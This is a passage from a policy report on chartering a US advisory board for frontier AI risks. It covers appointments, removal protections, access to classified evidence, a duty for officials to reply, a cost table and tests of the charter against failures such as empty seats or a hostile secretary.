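These are all proposals, so they provide no evidence on whether triggers keep a board active. A broad trigger would produce false alarms, while a narrow one would let a developer avoid review by deciding that its model fell just short of the threshold. For that reason, the fourth clause also counts reports from other people and actions by officials.

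### Appointments, removal and conflicts

A charter could split appointments between Congress and the secretary, following the National Security Commission on AI, most of whose members Congress chose. No single appointer could then leave the board without a quorum, but the split would bring party politics into the choice of experts. Letting the secretary appoint everyone is simpler and probably produces a more coherent group, but it makes the whole board depend on one office.

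Under Warner's bill, members would help choose their successors. They would vote on a replacement at least 90 days before a term ended. For other vacancies, the chair would nominate someone from the same category, and a majority would have to approve. This protects a board from a sponsor who forgets about it, but members might keep choosing people like themselves. A reserve list makes that less likely. Under the EU panel's rules, qualified applicants who don't get a seat go on a list from which the European Commission can replace a dismissed member. This charter could adopt a similar list and automatically seat the next suitable person after 60 days.

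The protection against removal also has to cover security clearances. Under Warner's bill, a member who fails to get a clearance, or whom the secretary decides to bar from classified information, must leave the board. A secretary could use that rule to remove a critic without giving a public reason. Keeping such members and excluding them only from classified sessions would be safer, although this would create two classes of member.

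Warner would allow employees of AI companies to vote unless they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit". This test is hard to apply to the board's main work, because a threshold for dangerous models affects every frontier developer. It would exclude those employees from most of the important votes if read strictly, and from almost none if read loosely. The sixth clause keeps them off the board but lets them give evidence. The board would lose some of the people with the most recent knowledge of frontier models, and the ban on shares could rule out former employees too.

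### Access to secrets

Under Warner's bill, the commerce secretary would sponsor board members for top-secret clearances, and the director of national intelligence would make sure they could see relevant cyber threat information. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The board would not get that access, so its charter would need a rule requiring the NSA to share serious findings with it.

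Companies will say more if they know what will happen to the information. The DHS draft shielded documents that companies supplied voluntarily from freedom of information requests, and it barred regulators from using them for enforcement if the board was the only source. The second protection has a serious drawback, because a company could admit a dangerous lapse to the board and a regulator could not act on the admission. A compromise would keep the documents out of lawsuits and public files but let the board alert a regulator to an immediate danger, though this would make some companies less candid.

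The illustrative board has no subpoena power. An investigator needs that power to establish what happened in an attack, but a body that mainly advises on future safeguards can often work from evidence the government already holds. Publishing a company's refusal to provide evidence puts some pressure on it, though far less than a court order. Even the DHS draft let only federal members vote on subpoenas.

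### Does a duty to reply work?

A legal duty to answer advice helps the public see what officials have decided, but there is little evidence that it makes officials accept it. The best record comes from Britain's climate advisers. A minister must answer their annual progress report in Parliament by 15 October, under the part of the Climate Change Act 2008 titled *The Committee on Climate Change*. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) examined 700 recommendations made between 2009 and 2020. The government replied to 592 and accepted about 136 of those (23 percent), but only about three of the 136 (2 percent) in full.

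CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing on the same research, reports that the government rejected 47 percent of the recommendations on cutting emissions and was non-committal about another 31 percent. Repeating advice may help, since the government was nearly five times as likely to accept repeated advice as new advice on adapting to climate change, though later events, rather than the repetition, may have persuaded it.

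The deadline for the government's reply has not been firm either, because the minister can extend it by an order that stands unless Parliament objects. The UK Government (2023) replied to the 2022 report on 30 March 2023, five and a half months after the usual date. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (2023) moved that year's deadline to 31 October, and NQA's *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2024) records that the next one moved to 19 December.

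Since November 2009, most organisations that receive a safety recommendation from a coroner in the Australian state of Victoria have had to reply within three months, and the court publishes the replies. In *What happens to coroners’ recommendations for improving public health and safety?*, Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues (2014) surveyed the recipients. They had implemented 37 percent of the recommendations, rejected 27 percent, and already taken the recommended action in 36 percent. For about half of the recommendations they implemented, they said that having to reply publicly was an important reason. But a study from before the duty began found that organisations in Victoria at least partly accepted 39 percent of recommendations. The two studies are not directly comparable, but they give no sign that the duty to reply led to a large increase in acceptance.

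Some recipients do not reply at all. In England and Wales, anyone who receives a coroner's report on preventing future deaths has 56 days to say what they have done or why they will do nothing, according to *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision*. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* examined a set of these reports on deaths involving blood-thinning drugs. Health service bodies had answered 51 percent of those sent to them, and government bodies had answered five out of 17. *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022* found published replies from fewer than half of recipients.

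To support the ninth clause, each recommendation should name one official who must accept it, reject it or give a date for deciding. An overdue reply should go on the agenda of the next public meeting, and the secretary should not be able to extend the deadline alone. The reply to secret advice could be confidential, with a copy sent to the responsible committees of Congress and a public note that an exchange took place. The main drawback is probably that a secretary who has to reject advice in public may prefer not to ask for it, which is another reason to let others refer questions. Staff time is probably a smaller problem, since 79 percent of the organisations in Victoria spent less than $20,000 on a reply.

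### Review or expiry

FACA's two-year limit makes agencies regularly reconsider each advisory committee, but it also lets useful ones lapse through neglect. Congress exempted the National AI Advisory Committee from this limit. A board with no expiry date could continue after it stopped being useful, so the tenth clause requires GAO to check whether anyone uses its advice. Congress could instead set an end date, perhaps after eight years. That would push Congress to debate the board's future, but if it were busy or divided, it might let the board end without a debate.

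### What would it cost?

Two of the prices come from the NSABB's budget, and the others are assumptions. The board's running costs, divided by 25 seats and three meetings, come to roughly $2,000 per member per meeting. Its staff allowance comes to about $218,000 per year of full-time work.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled meetings | 15 members × 4 meetings × $2,000 | $120,000 |
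| Extra full meetings, online | 15 members × 2 meetings × $1,000 | $30,000 |
| Duty panel, online | 5 members × 6 sessions × $1,000 | $30,000 |
| Reading and drafting | 15 members × 10 days × $700 | $105,000 |
| Staff | 6 people × $218,000 | $1,308,000 |
| Outside technical tests | 2 contracts × $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Clearances and secure facilities | Lump sum | $150,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,243,000** |
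| NSABB, for comparison | Up to 25 members, about 3 meetings, 0.2 staff-years | $190,666 |

This version costs almost 12 times as much as the NSABB, and well over half of the money pays for staff. They would include a director, an administrator, a security officer and three analysts, who could follow biology, cyberattacks and model testing between meetings. The total depends heavily on salaries. The National Biodefense Science Board's charter implies about $115,000 per staff-year, which would lower the total to $1.6 million. With two staff at the higher rate and no outside tests, the board would cost $871,000 but would rely on the government and the companies for almost all its technical evidence.

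Averchenkova et al. (2018) reported in *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* that Britain's climate committee had an average budget of £3.7 million a year. They warned that budget cuts and slow ministerial approval of new members could put its work at risk.

### Testing the charter against five failures

If no official called a meeting, the fixed dates and the chair's power to act would help keep the board working, and five members could open a question if the chair did not act. Congress would also have to waive the rule that a federal officer must attend every meeting, because otherwise the officer could stop the board by staying away. The department could still withhold staff and travel money, but the members could meet online. The charter could not keep the board active if its members lost interest.

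Empty seats are harder to prevent at the beginning. Congress created the Independent Payment Advisory Board in 2010 to restrain spending on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans. It was to have 15 full-time experts, whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. Seven years later it had no members, according to KFF's *FAQs* (2017), and Congress repealed it in 2018. The law had told the health secretary to propose savings if the board did not, which was a sensible precaution but also made an empty board easier to tolerate. Under the illustrative charter, if the secretary appointed nobody, the board would still have eight members, two more than the minimum quorum. But if congressional leaders also refused to appoint anyone, the board would never start. Recruitment can be slow even when the sponsor wants a board. The EU opened its call for panel members on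 16 June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), and appointed them 50 weeks later. By comparison, the 120 days that Warner's bill allows between enactment and the first meeting look optimistic.

An expired charter is the easiest failure to prevent, because Congress can write a law that keeps the charter in force until Congress changes it. Congress could still repeal the law or stop funding the board, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

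The charter would help protect the board from a secretary who tried to dismiss everyone. The secretary would have no authority over the eight members Congress chose, would need cause to remove the other seven, and could not block replacements from the reserve list. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no such protection. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reports that four Democratic senators asked the Department of Homeland Security to bring it back. It had not returned by July 2026.

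A president might still claim the power to dismiss all 15 members. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026, so establishing a board by statute is almost the only way Congress can make it last. The ruling may not apply to people who only give advice, but the members would probably have to sue to find out. The National Science Board was established by statute, and its 22 members still lost their seats.

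The last test is an urgent, confidential finding. Suppose the NSA discovers a week before a release that a model can help novices attack hospital networks. The duty panel would meet by the third day and advise by the fifth, and the secretary would have to answer by the seventh, just in time for the release. Congress would have to authorise the panel to advise the secretary directly, because a working group of the NSABB cannot otherwise report to a federal official. If the finding arrived three days before the release, the panel could do little more than ask the developer to wait. Earlier access to the model would help more than a faster panel. With the 21 days in Warner's bill, if the problem were found on the first day, there would be two weeks left to fix it after the secretary's answer. The charter could not make the developer delay, so the secretary would need separate legal powers, such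 as those in the FRONTIER Act.

### Which host?

A board can most easily get classified briefings and the results of official model tests if it sits inside a government department. In the United States, the most likely choice is the Commerce Department. Warner would put his board there, and the FRONTIER Act would give the department an under secretary for AI security, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But Commerce also promotes American business, and a department can withhold staff and information from a board it dislikes.

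A board that belonged to Congress would be safer from the president and could question agencies more freely. But its members might wait much longer for secret evidence, and a new majority could close it by cutting off its funding.

A national academy's committees are better protected because they fall outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, need no federal charter, and have members whom no official can dismiss. But they need a contract to pay for their work, and they have no right to see a company's unreleased model.

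An international body could survive a hostile government in any one country, as the OPCW's science board probably would. It could also compare developers in several countries. But governments are unlikely to show it their best intelligence, and the United States already objects to the UN's panel.

A department is the most practical host for urgent and secret cases, despite its weaknesses, provided that Congress appoints some of the board's members. The National Academies could keep the reserve list, and Congress could pay them in advance for a public study of AI misuse that would begin automatically if the board missed two scheduled meetings in a row. The study could not replace confidential advice, but it would bring outside scrutiny within months to a department that let its board go dormant.
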